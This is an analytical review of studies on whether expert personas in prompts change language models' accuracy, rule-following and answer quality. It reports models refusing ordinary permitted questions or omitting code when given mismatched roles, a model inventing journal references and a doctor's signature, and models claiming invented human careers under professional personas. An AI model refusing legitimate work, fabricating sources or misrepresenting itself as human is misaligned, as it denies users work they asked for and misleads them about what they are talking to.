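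No expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the question. For example, the physics expert persona did not beat the baseline on physics questions. The only statistically significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points.

In five of the six models, no expert role produced a significant gain on MMLU-Pro, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved modestly under all five expert roles they report for it, including a gain of 8.9 points with the engineering expert. They suspect a quirk of that model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gain on the same questions.

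Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that people assumed personas would really help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". This is consistent with the large gains on GPT-3.5, and with the idea that later training already makes a model answer as a competent author would.

### How much weight the study can bear

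The baseline already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", which may have left an expert role less to add, but probably not much less. Zheng and colleagues also found no gain when they compared roles with no role at all, and a 2026 experiment found none over a baseline of "You are a helpful assistant".

The results also call for caution because eleven roles, six models and two benchmarks allow up to 132 comparisons with the baseline. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make six or seven of them look significant, and about half of those would be gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain with the young child role is therefore no reason to add a child persona to custom instructions. Chance is a less convincing explanation for Gemini 2.0 Flash's improvement under five roles, although a low baseline score would have made all five look like improvements.

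The study could also have missed a small benefit. The 95% interval for the engineering expert's gain (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 3.3 to 14.8 points. If the other comparisons were about as uncertain, the study could easily have failed to detect a real gain of two or three points. The results are good evidence against a large, general benefit from expert roles, but weaker evidence against a small one.

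All six models are also old by now. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and even the newest of the six date from 2025.

### Contrary evidence on older models

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, report much better results for roles, with gains of up to 44 points. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks of mathematics, common sense and reading. Their prompt, which combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step, beat both the plain question and "Let's think step by step" in about two-thirds of the model-benchmark pairs.

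The comparison favours the roles, however, because Khan and colleagues show only the best role and prompt position for each pair, but tried each baseline only once. They tried most open models with two roles in three positions, for six attempts, and some OpenAI models with 24. On a test the size of AQuA, the best of six equally good prompts would beat the average by nearly 4 points by chance if their scores varied independently. Khan and colleagues ran no significance tests and warn against reading much into small gains.

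The 44-point gain is also less impressive than it looks. Google's Gemma 3 12B went from 23.2% without a role to 67.3% with one on AQuA, where guessing would score 20%. But it solved over 85% of the GSM8K problems without a role, so it was probably not guessing at algebra. More likely, the scoring program misread the format of many of its baseline answers. On OpenBookQA, a common-sense benchmark, its score fell from 85.4% with the plain question to 51.4% with the role.

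A smaller experiment in the same paper used the role without the step-by-step instruction. Across six models and three benchmarks, accuracy rose in 11 of 18 cases, fell in six and stayed the same in one. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose for all six models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. This is the paper's best evidence that a role alone can help, although Khan and colleagues again used the roles and positions that had already done best.

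None of the 20 models is a reasoning model, which works at length before giving its visible answer, so any gains that come from extra working may not carry over to current models.

Other studies of expert roles have found mixed results. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert roles often improved performance or made no difference and occasionally lowered it, while irrelevant details such as names often lowered it. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), even the shortest expert role lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%.

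### Tests on models of 2026

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) is the closest repeat on a newer model. Kassis works at K-Dense, a company that publishes 503 free profiles of scientific and engineering professions. A typical profile opens with a role and continues for about 2,500 words on the profession's methods, tools and common mistakes. Kassis tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 4,488 science questions under five system prompts and scored the answers by fixed rules, with no LLM judge.

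| System prompt | What it was for a neurology question | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "You are a helpful assistant." | – |
| Role only | One sentence: an experienced neurologist | about −0.1 points |
| Full profile | The neurologist's whole profile | −0.6 points |
| General guide | Advice on careful science, with no field named | about +0.3 points |
| Mismatched profile | The profile of a quantum-computing scientist | about −0.3 points |

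Kassis reports the difference between the full profile and each alternative, and the approximate figures are calculated from those differences by subtraction. The differences are all tiny. The 95% interval for the full profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2 points, much narrower than the Wharton interval, so any average gain on these questions is likely to be very small. The profile made each answer 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive, while the one-sentence role cost about the same as the baseline.

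A technical fault in this experiment could easily have looked like proof that an expert profile improves accuracy. On one benchmark, provider errors caused 27.9% of the first requests with the short baseline to fail, compared with 1.2% for the full profile. If Kassis had counted those failures as wrong answers, the profile would have been 17.6 points ahead. But the mismatched profile did just as well when scored that way, so the advantage came from something about long prompts, not from knowledge of the field. The advantage almost disappeared after Kassis repeated the failed requests.

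Kassis also gave Gemini 60 bioinformatics problems to solve with software tools, over many steps. It solved 56.7% with the baseline prompt and 46.7% with the bioinformatician's profile. The product resends the system prompt at every step, so the long profile used up the fixed allowance of text sooner. With the profile, 88 of 180 attempts ran out of text or time, compared with 61 with the baseline. In the first of three runs, 88% of the attempts that finished were successful with either prompt. The profile seems to have slowed the work more than it worsened the reasoning.

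Kassis's employer makes the profiles, so any bias would more likely have favoured them. But the test covered only one model, at a low reasoning setting, and its questions had short, checkable answers.

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 12 programming tasks, with five attempts per task. The researchers wrote life stories for two software engineers, one thorough and one minimalist, and gave them to the models as system prompts. Neither persona improved the code. Opus passed 92% of the automatic checks without a persona, 87% as the thorough engineer and 90% as the minimalist. GPT-5.5 passed 97% without one and 96% as either engineer. Because both models scored so high without a persona, the experiment had little room to show a gain. It is better evidence of whether such personas do harm than of whether they can help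 on harder work.

### Roles that lower accuracy

Low-knowledge roles have a clearer effect than expert ones. In the Wharton study, the toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse under all three low-knowledge roles. In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 45.3% on AQuA in the role of a "math rookie" who always makes mistakes, 8 points below its baseline. When Khan and colleagues changed "expert" to "amateur" in their prompts, the score fell in all 18 comparisons, though sometimes by less than 1%.

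A model can score lower because the scoring program can't read its answers, even if its reasoning is no worse. Khan and colleagues also tested the role of a poet, and one open model's score on AQuA dropped from 55.5% to 3.9%. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so many of the model's answers probably contained no letter that the scoring program could use.

Many people could end up with a mismatched expert persona, because a saved physicist persona also receives questions about contracts and recipes. In the Wharton study, when Gemini 2.5 Flash's assigned expertise did not fit the question, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts per question (42%), usually on the grounds that it lacked the knowledge. The model could attempt the same questions without the role, so the refusals came from the role rather than from missing knowledge.

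Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar in the programming experiment. As a control, Salomon and colleagues included a research librarian's life story that didn't mention code or refusing requests. As the librarian, Opus passed 67% of the checks, down from 92%. It added a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer" in 55 of 60 replies, and 12 replies contained no code.

Those 12 replies scored zero. If they had scored as well as the baseline, the loss would have been about three-quarters smaller. Salomon and colleagues decided to count the disclaimers and refusals only after seeing them. GPT-5.5 stayed at 95% as the librarian and refused none of the tasks, but 12 tasks are too few to show how general the difference between the two models is. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also unaffected by the mismatched profiles in Kassis's experiment, even when it answered dermatology questions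 as a brain-computer interface engineer.

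## Why do results differ between tasks, models and wordings?

A role can improve some answers and worsen others, so an average change near zero can hide larger effects on particular tasks. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026), Hu, Rostami and Thomason argue that this happens because a role helps with what a model learned in post-training, such as format, tone and when to refuse, but interferes with recalling facts learned in pre-training. If they are right, users could tell from the task alone whether a role is worth adding.

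### Recall and alignment

Hu and colleagues tested six open models with 12 roles. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician and a software engineer, and the others were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. They tested each role at three lengths, roughly 5, 75 and 150 tokens (words or parts of words). The shortest maths role was "You are a mathematician." The longest added lists of mathematical fields and common mistakes, and an instruction to double-check every step.

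Every length lowered accuracy on MMLU. The shortest version lowered it from 71.6% to 68.0%, the drop mentioned earlier, and the longest lowered it to 66.3%.

Results were more mixed on MT-Bench, in which an LLM judge scores written answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10. With the longest matching role, scores rose in five of the eight categories: writing, role-play, reasoning (+0.40), science (+0.60) and extracting information from a text (+0.65). They fell in coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and maths (−0.10).

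The safety monitor role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers. The shortest version of the role raised it by half as much.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a role may switch the model into an instruction-following mode, which takes up capacity that "would otherwise be devoted to factual recall". They did not look inside the models to test this.

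### Problems with the explanation

The explanation depends on sorting tasks into those that rely on pre-training and those that rely on post-training, and the sorting seems to follow the results. Hu and colleagues list reasoning as an ability that comes from pre-training. But they count MT-Bench's reasoning questions, where scores rose, as a post-training task because a structured answer helps there. They count the maths questions, where scores fell, as a pre-training task because they need strict logic. They group science with the tasks that depend on tone and format, even though it needs facts. In a proper test, researchers would sort the tasks before seeing the scores.

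Most of the headline figures also match the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in the paper's full table, so they seem to come from that model. The changes below are for the three ordinary chat models in that table, each given the role that matched the category.

| Category | Expected change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Gain | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
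| Role-play | Gain | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Reasoning | Gain | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
| Extraction | Gain | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
| Science | Gain | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
| Maths | Loss | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Coding | Loss | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Humanities | Loss | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |

Qwen and Llama moved in the same direction in seven of the eight categories, which is some evidence of a real pattern. Mistral got worse in all eight, including the five that should improve if the explanation is right. Without a role, Mistral also had by far the highest MT-Bench score (8.74, against 7.56 and 7.23) but the lowest MMLU score, so something besides the role may have differed in its test. In the table, Qwen's gain in extraction is 0.20, not the 0.65 given in the paper's text. Averaged over all eight categories, Qwen scored 7.56 without a role and 7.53 with one.

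Each category has only ten questions, so a single answer can change the category's score a lot. For example, Mistral was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36 and scored 9 out of 10. When told to act as a mathematician, it counted nine rolls with a total below 3, when there is only one, and scored 1.5. That one question lowered its maths average by 0.75, more than Qwen's whole loss in coding.

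### What the MMLU losses measure

MMLU has 14,042 questions, so chance can't explain the losses there. But Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and counted the most probable letter as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer.

A chat model's most probable answer letter can differ from the answer it writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared scoring by letter probability with scoring by written answer in six older chat models. For Llama 2 7B, the two methods disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by letter probability but 41.0% by written answer. The accuracy gap was under one percentage point for the three Mistral models. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally scored better on MMLU.

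Text placed before a multiple-choice question can greatly change the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters. In one test, Wang and colleagues put a sample question with the answer C before survey questions. Llama 2 70B then gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly. A role could also change these probabilities without affecting the model's knowledge.

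When Llama 3.1 8B was given roles, its MMLU score fell from 68.4% to 46.3%, and its social sciences score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that nearly always chose the same letter would also score about this badly, however much it knew, and something like this may have happened here.

Hu and colleagues used the helpful assistant role instead of an expert for the social sciences and MMLU's mixed "other" group. Their full table shows no change in Qwen's science and humanities scores under the matching expert roles, so its whole loss came from the two groups without an expert role. Their text, however, reports losses in all four groups. Llama lost about 14 points in both science and the humanities, even with matching expert roles.

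Tests that score written answers have mostly found that expert roles matched to the question cause much smaller losses, or none, as in the Wharton study by Basil and colleagues. The MMLU results are therefore weak evidence that a role makes a model worse at recalling facts.

### Refusals and format

The safety result fits the explanation better, but we can learn little about expertise from it. The longest safety monitor role includes an instruction to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", which is close to a direct order to refuse. The 17.7-point gain on JailbreakBench amounts to 14 more refusals across the 79 prompts used. Hu and colleagues report no results for harmless requests, so the model may have refused more of those too, as Gupta and Tanwisuth found with other safety prompts.

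Later evidence contradicts Hu and colleagues' further claim that roles help a model follow a requested format. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models real users' requests with and without a role, and added rules that a program could check, such as "Please respond in exactly 8 sentences". In all eight models, the role lowered the share of answers that obeyed every rule, by 17 to 30 percentage points. The losses were largest for rules about the text itself and smaller for rules about its outer structure. Models typically learn to follow such rules in post-training, so on Hu and colleagues' account the role should have helped.

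The kind of help a user wants may predict the effect better than the stage of training does. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) separates requests for advice from requests to explain a concept. A general expert role raised the average score on advice negligibly, from 4.376 to 4.387, and lowered the score on concepts from 4.435 to 4.330. The paper attributes this larger change to extra terminology, hedging and detail that made explanations harder to read.

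### Models trained on another model's reasoning

Two of Hu and colleagues' six models were small ones that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, its much larger reasoning model, by training them on R1's answers. Averaged across the two, each of the 12 roles raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, even when the role was unrelated to the question. The distilled Qwen model, for example, scored 5.10 in coding without a role, 6.55 as a software engineer and 6.33 on average across all 12 roles.

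Hu and colleagues point out that the distillation data was mostly reasoning, code and science, and they think any long text before the question can set off the kind of working the models practised on that data. Roles had a similar effect on GPT-3.5 in Kong and colleagues' experiment. Hu and colleagues did not test a neutral paragraph of the same length, which would show whether the text needs to contain a role.

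The pattern also doesn't hold in every case. The distilled Qwen model's maths score fell from 8.25 to 7.55 with the mathematician role, although practised reasoning would be expected to help with maths problems. Across all eight categories, matching roles raised the distilled Llama model's average from 6.51 to 6.73 but slightly lowered the distilled Qwen model's, from 6.78 to 6.73.

Both models refused almost no harmful requests, with or without a role. Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation had erased the original models' safety training and that a role can only strengthen behaviour the model still has. That may be true, but they cut off each reply after 256 tokens. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so some replies may have ended before the model could refuse.

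### Longer and more precise roles

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, longer roles mostly had larger effects, both good and bad. But the longer roles also included instructions on how to work, so length wasn't the only difference. The longest extraction role includes instructions never to invent information and to use tables, lists or JSON where needed. The medium maths role calls for "only essential steps", which could remove some of the working that helps a model calculate correctly. Either set of instructions could change the score even if the prompt didn't assign a role. Kassis's much longer profiles barely affected Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy, so length alone need not do much harm on a newer model.

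*Principled Personas* tested how specific a role should be. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues ran nine open models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks covering facts, mathematics and logic. For each question, another model wrote a broad, a focused and a niche role, such as an expert in history, ancient history and Minoan civilization.

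Narrowing the role by one step raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average. The focused and niche roles beat the baseline significantly, but a fixed role for the whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology", did not.

But some of the gain from niche roles may come from hints about the solution. "You are an expert in elastic collisions" identifies the kind of physics problem the model faces. In another task, the model must answer from a passage deliberately altered to state something false. The sample role for that task describes an expert who applies the passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is the rule for getting the question right.

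The choice of role matters little when the model only has to pick a label. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested ten roles and polite openings on classification tasks, and none changed accuracy by more than 1.2 points. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a role lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while a rule about uncertainty lowered it by 3.

### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues judged roles by three criteria:

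- **Expertise advantage:** a model with a matching expert role should do at least as well as the same model without one.
- **Robustness:** irrelevant details, such as a name, should not change accuracy.
- **Fidelity:** relevant details should change accuracy in the expected order, so a model in the role of a graduate should do better than one in the role of someone with only primary schooling.

Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best, improving on 10 of the 27 tasks with focused roles and getting worse on none. Gemma 2 27B got worse on six tasks with niche roles and better on three. Across all models, expert roles helped or made no difference in history, but did harm or made no difference in physics and engineering.

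The robustness test used 12 names ("Your name is Fatima") and six favourite colours ("Your favorite color is green"). In the worst case, such details lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. The share of tasks with a significant effect ranged from 14% to 59%. The highest share was for colours with Llama 3.1 70B, one of the largest models.

These figures overstate the problem for a typical name, because the researchers recorded only the most harmful name or colour for each task. If names had no effect and each of the 12 had an independent 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful by luck, at least one would look harmful in 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%, of tasks. For six colours, the figure is 14%. The highest shares are well above these chance levels, and a separate analysis of the average effect also found that irrelevant details lowered accuracy. Some of the largest drops could still come from changes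 in answer format, because a program extracted the answers by looking for fixed patterns.

These experiments gave the model its own name or favourite colour, whereas a personal profile in custom instructions usually gives the user's name or hobbies.

For fidelity, the researchers compared every pair of roles and calculated

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

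A τ of 1 means the whole ranking came out as expected. Six levels of education make 15 pairs, so if only the top two swap places, τ is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order of education in 51% to 88% of tasks, but the Qwen models mostly showed no clear order. On average, each extra level of education added 0.7 points, and each step towards a better match between the expert and the subject added 0.2.

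Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried three remedies. One added rules, including "Attributes that do not contribute to the task should not influence reasoning", another had the model answer without a role and then revise its answer in the role, and the third combined the two. These remedies made results worse overall on the smaller models. On the two largest, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, they reduced the harm from irrelevant details and kept the expert roles from making answers worse. A user who saves a role can avoid the problem more simply by leaving out names and hobbies that the task doesn't need.

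### Where the role goes and which model receives it

Where a role is placed also matters more for some models than for others. Hu and colleagues tested the same roles in the system prompt and in the user's message. Llama's gains were larger and its losses smaller when the role was in the system prompt. Placement made little difference for Qwen or for Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral.

Experiments with other kinds of instruction haven't found one best place to put them either. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models long lists of rules. With 160 rules, two models did better with the list in the system prompt, two did better with it in the user's message, and one showed no difference. In *SCOPE* (2025), a software agent solved 46.06% of tasks with its guidelines in the system prompt, 41.21% with them in the user's message, and 35.76% with them split between the two. These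 percentages are consistent with a test of 165 tasks, in which case the system prompt would have beaten the user's message by only eight tasks.

Hu and colleagues think that models with more training on system prompts react more strongly to roles, but this doesn't hold across their own tests. Llama lost far more accuracy on MMLU than Mistral, which has no default system prompt, but Mistral's MT-Bench scores changed more than any other model's.

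Current models also react to different parts of the same text. In the programming experiment by Salomon and colleagues, the minimalist engineer's life story shortened Claude Opus 4.8's replies by 30% and GPT-5.5's by 25%. That story mentions that his code tends to be short, so both models may just have followed that detail. The thorough engineer persona lengthened Opus's replies by 16% but shortened GPT-5.5's by 3%, and only Opus acted out the librarian's reluctance to program. The two models may have had different amounts of role-play training or give the system prompt different weight, but the experiment can't show which.

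### Using a role only where it helps

If a role helps with some questions and harms others, the obvious remedy is to use it selectively. Hu and colleagues built a method for this called PRISM (Persona Routing via Intent-based Self-Modeling), in which a model learns from its own answers:

1. For each of the 12 roles, the model writes questions that it expects the role to help with.
2. It answers every question twice, with the role and without it.
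3. It compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The role wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
4. The researchers train a gate, a small network that reads the model's activations for a question and predicts whether the role would win.
5. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the questions where the role won. The adapter teaches the model to answer as it did with the role, but without the role's text.

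In the last step, training reduces this quantity:

D( p(y | role, x) ‖ p_adapter(y | x) )

As before, x is the question and y the answer. D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The gate gives each new question a number from 0 to 1. If the number is 0.5 or above, the adapter switches on. Otherwise, the original model answers.

The comparison in step 3 replaced an earlier version in which the model scored each answer separately. In that version, Mistral scored its answers higher when it wrote them as a mathematician in 68 of 100 cases, although the role lowered its maths score on MT-Bench by 2.95. The researchers attributed this to a preference for longer answers.

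| Model | No role | Matching role in the prompt | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 64.6 | 70.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.9 | 71.4 | 81.5 |

These overall scores, out of 100, are averages of eight MT-Bench categories, four MMLU groups and three safety tests, so MT-Bench's 80 questions count for more than half of each score. MMLU scores stayed the same under PRISM, mainly because the gate rarely switched the adapter on for those questions (about 6% of the time with Qwen). The two distilled models gained at most 0.9 points because their gates sent more than 97% of questions to the original model.

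PRISM didn't keep every benefit of a role. The safety monitor prompt raised Llama's average refusal rate from 52.9% to 62.0%, but with PRISM the rate stayed at 52.9%. Qwen's gate made the right choice for only 68.8% of its training questions, compared with 53% for always choosing "no role". Even so, the results suggest that predicting whether to use a role is more promising than predicting which of 162 roles is best, which Zheng and colleagues had found barely better than chance.

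## What does an expert role change in open-ended answers?

Most requests to a chat model, such as a worried question about chest pain or a request to explain inflation, have no answer key. An expert role tends to make the answers longer and more detailed. It can also make them harder to read and less likely to follow other instructions, so whether the role helps depends on what the reader needs.

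### Depth against clarity

For *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues put together 1,140 questions for 38 kinds of expert in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question under four conditions. In the first it had no role, and in the second it had a one-sentence role such as "You are an expert economist". In the other two it had a longer role description from a library of 38. In one of these, a program picked the description most similar to the question. In the other, the program made a shortlist and Gemini Flash chose the best fit.

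Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with the condition behind each answer hidden. The table leaves out the plain similarity search, which had the lowest average score (4.349).

| Quality | No role | One-sentence role | Role chosen by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Expert depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.780 |
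| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Up-to-date facts | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.911 |
| Published average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The role Gemini chose raised depth by 0.285 and lowered clarity by 0.346, while the average barely changed. The one-sentence role produced about two-thirds of that gain in depth and half of the loss in clarity, so the role itself causes at least part of both changes. The longer descriptions also encouraged professional terminology, which could explain why they reduced clarity more. Safety improved only with the longer descriptions and fell slightly with the one-sentence role, so the expert label probably did not cause the improvement.

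The published averages differ from the plain means of the six scores, which are 4.330 both without a role and with Gemini's choice. The judge may have scored up-to-date facts only where they mattered, which would raise the averages because those scores were low. Without that quality, the mean is slightly higher with Gemini's choice (4.413) than without a role (4.406). Which condition scores higher therefore depends on the weighting, and the published difference between the two was not statistically significant.

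The kind of question mattered more. Like the one-sentence role, Gemini's choice helped slightly with requests for advice (+0.027) and harmed explanations by a larger amount (−0.116). Someone who asks about chest pain on the stairs may welcome an expert's caution and list of next steps, while someone who asks how higher interest rates reduce inflation mostly wants to understand the answer. Three-quarters of the questions were requests for advice, so the overall average understates the harm for a person who mainly wants explanations.

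Answers with the chosen role also scored best in medicine (4.457, against 4.394 without a role) and psychology (4.445 against 4.389), while answers without a role scored best in the other four fields. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because medicine and psychology involve more advice. They do not report scores for each type of question within each field, which would show whether that is the reason.

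These differences are small and come from one small model from 2024. Claude Haiku assigned the accuracy scores, and nobody checked the answers against sources. The longer role descriptions also led to longer answers, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM judge can score answers as deeper because they are longer or use more technical vocabulary.

### Real requests with and without a role

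Ji and colleagues also measured the content of the answers in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which roles made models break more rules. They took requests from two public collections of chat logs, choosing conversations in which a user had assigned a role, and rewrote each request in two versions, one with the role and one without. The role was a phrase in the user's message, such as "as a data scientist", so the experiment did not test roles in a system prompt or in custom instructions. Each model received both versions of about 1,340 tasks.

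Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B played the user for up to five turns and also judged the answers. For each task, it wrote checklists of three to seven yes-or-no questions, based on the version without the role, and applied them to both answers. A separate program checked the added rules.

| Model | Expert depth | Completeness | Avoiding unsupported detail | Answers obeying every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
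| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.45 | 76.9% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.60 | 80.3% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.05 | 80.3% → 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.67 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.91 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −0.95 | 74.9% → 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.59 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.84 | 89.0% → 58.9% |

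In the three middle columns, 20 points equal one point on the judge's scale of 1 to 5. Completeness means that a plan, table or program has all the parts it needs.

One request was for a method, with Python code, to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. Given the role of a data scientist, it named a technique for data in which few patients have sepsis and warned that the large amounts of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

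Few gains were that large, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not improve. Some of the average gain comes from longer answers. Across the four Qwen models, the expert role raised the judge's depth score by 0.97 points, but by only 0.46 when the paired answers were similar in length. The gain in completeness fell from 0.69 to 0.23 in the same comparison.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge. Ji and colleagues had four models score the same 200 pairs of answers, all written by Qwen3.5-397B. The gain in depth was 0.35 points according to Qwen, 0.37 according to Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.28 according to GPT-5.4 and only 0.05 according to Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate also changes a lot with the sample, as Qwen's figure here is about a third of the 0.96 it gave the same model on the full set. All four judges rated the answers written with the role as more complete, by 0.49 to 0.63 points. In a separate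 check, three people's ratings of depth closely matched Qwen's.

Among the judges, Qwen and Gemini rated the content slightly more correct with the role, while GPT-5.4 and Claude rated it slightly less correct. We would expect this disagreement if roles have little effect on accuracy, as the benchmark results suggest.

The averages may also overstate the effect on everyday requests. All the tasks came from people who had chosen to assign a role, and the main analysis kept only tasks with medium or high "discrimination", apparently those most likely to separate good answers from poor ones.

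### Could rewritten prompts explain the lost obedience?

Each request carried only one to three added rules, so the drop in rule-following is surprisingly large. One user wanted a search pattern for mentions of a "13th month" salary in German text, and the added rule banned commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and passed. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, notes and examples containing four commas. The answer included a remark that the pattern had no commas, as instructed, so the model had applied the rule only to the pattern.

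Length alone does not explain the loss, which hardly changed when Ji and colleagues controlled for answer length. A role could still plausibly cause failures by making answers longer, because experts usually explain their answers, and every extra sentence is another chance to break a rule about words or punctuation.

The results are also strangely uniform. We can divide each model's loss by its score without the role to see what share of its obedience disappeared. For Qwen3.5-4B, the calculation is

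(76.9 − 52.4) / 76.9 = 32%

With the expert role, the other three Qwen models, Gemini and Llama lost 33% or 34%. The largest Qwen model lost almost the same share as the smallest, though it has about 100 times as many parameters. Only GPT-5.4 (26%) and Claude (23%) lost noticeably less.

A uniform loss could arise if something in about a third of the role prompts made the rules hard for any model to follow. For example, when Ji and colleagues rewrote a request without its role, they may also have removed wording that competed with the added rules. But they say both versions kept the same content, length and rule sentences, and in the one example where they print both prompts, the only difference is the phrase "as a data scientist". Alternatively, roles may push most models toward the same explanatory style, which breaks the same rules. That would fit the larger losses on rules about the text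 itself, such as forbidden words and closing phrases.

Researchers could check how much rewriting alone matters by rewriting each request twice without a role and comparing how well models follow the two versions. For now, the evidence for the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, because all eight models showed it and a program scored the answers. Its size is much less certain, especially for a role saved in custom instructions.

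### Unsupported detail

Ji and colleagues' table only weakly supports their conclusion that roles also increase unsupported detail. The score for avoiding such detail changed by less than 2.5 points in every model. It rose significantly for GPT-5.4, contrary to their conclusion, and the changes for the two largest Qwen models could be due to chance.

A direct comparison gave a much clearer result than the checklist. When Qwen had to choose which of two answers better avoided unsupported detail, it chose the one written with the expert role only 22% to 36% of the time. This test covered six of the models, but not GPT-5.4 or Claude. The two results can both be right. Nearly all average checklist scores were above 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for small differences to show, while a judge that has to choose between two answers can pick out a single doubtful statistic.

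The extra detail seems to come from the extra length. In the Qwen models, the role's effect on this score disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length. Longer answers leave more room for figures or names that nothing in the conversation supports.

Nobody checked whether the "unsupported" details were true, so a correct statistic that the model remembered from training could also count as a failure. Qwen3.5-397B failed this test in 7.3% of its replies with a role. About a third of those failures were statistics, and a quarter were names of people or institutions.

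Some of the details were plainly invented. One user asked for a detailed medical case study, with references to images, of a woman with hip and spine problems. Without a role, the model refused because the images did not exist. In the role of a "medical researcher", it wrote the study and later added a journal reference and the signature of a "Dr. A. Vance", chief of a hospital department. Its depth score rose from 1.0 to 5.0, and its score for avoiding unsupported detail fell from 5.0 to 2.6. Both changes mostly reflect the difference between refusing and answering, since a refusal contains neither expert reasoning nor invented references.

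The length of a conversation may affect answers more than the expert role does. In all four Qwen models, the score for avoiding unsupported detail fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second replies. Ji and colleagues scored the whole conversation up to each reply, so an invented source in the first reply could also lower later scores.

### Invented careers

A professional role can also lead a model to invent a career for itself. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open models four such roles. Diep asked each model how it had acquired its expertise, then asked about the source of its reasoning, the limits of its knowledge and the reliability of its account of itself. An LLM judge checked whether each answer acknowledged, even indirectly, that it came from an AI.

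| System prompt | First question | All four questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% |
| A helpful, harmless and honest AI assistant | 100% | 99.9% |
| A financial advisor who has helped hundreds of clients | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| A small business owner who built a successful restaurant | 0.6% | 34.3% |
| A classical musician who has toured internationally | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| A renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience | 3.8% | 24.0% |

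In the neurosurgeon role, Meta's Llama 4 Scout described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. It also mentioned its limitations, so its answers could sound suitably cautious even though they relied on an invented career.

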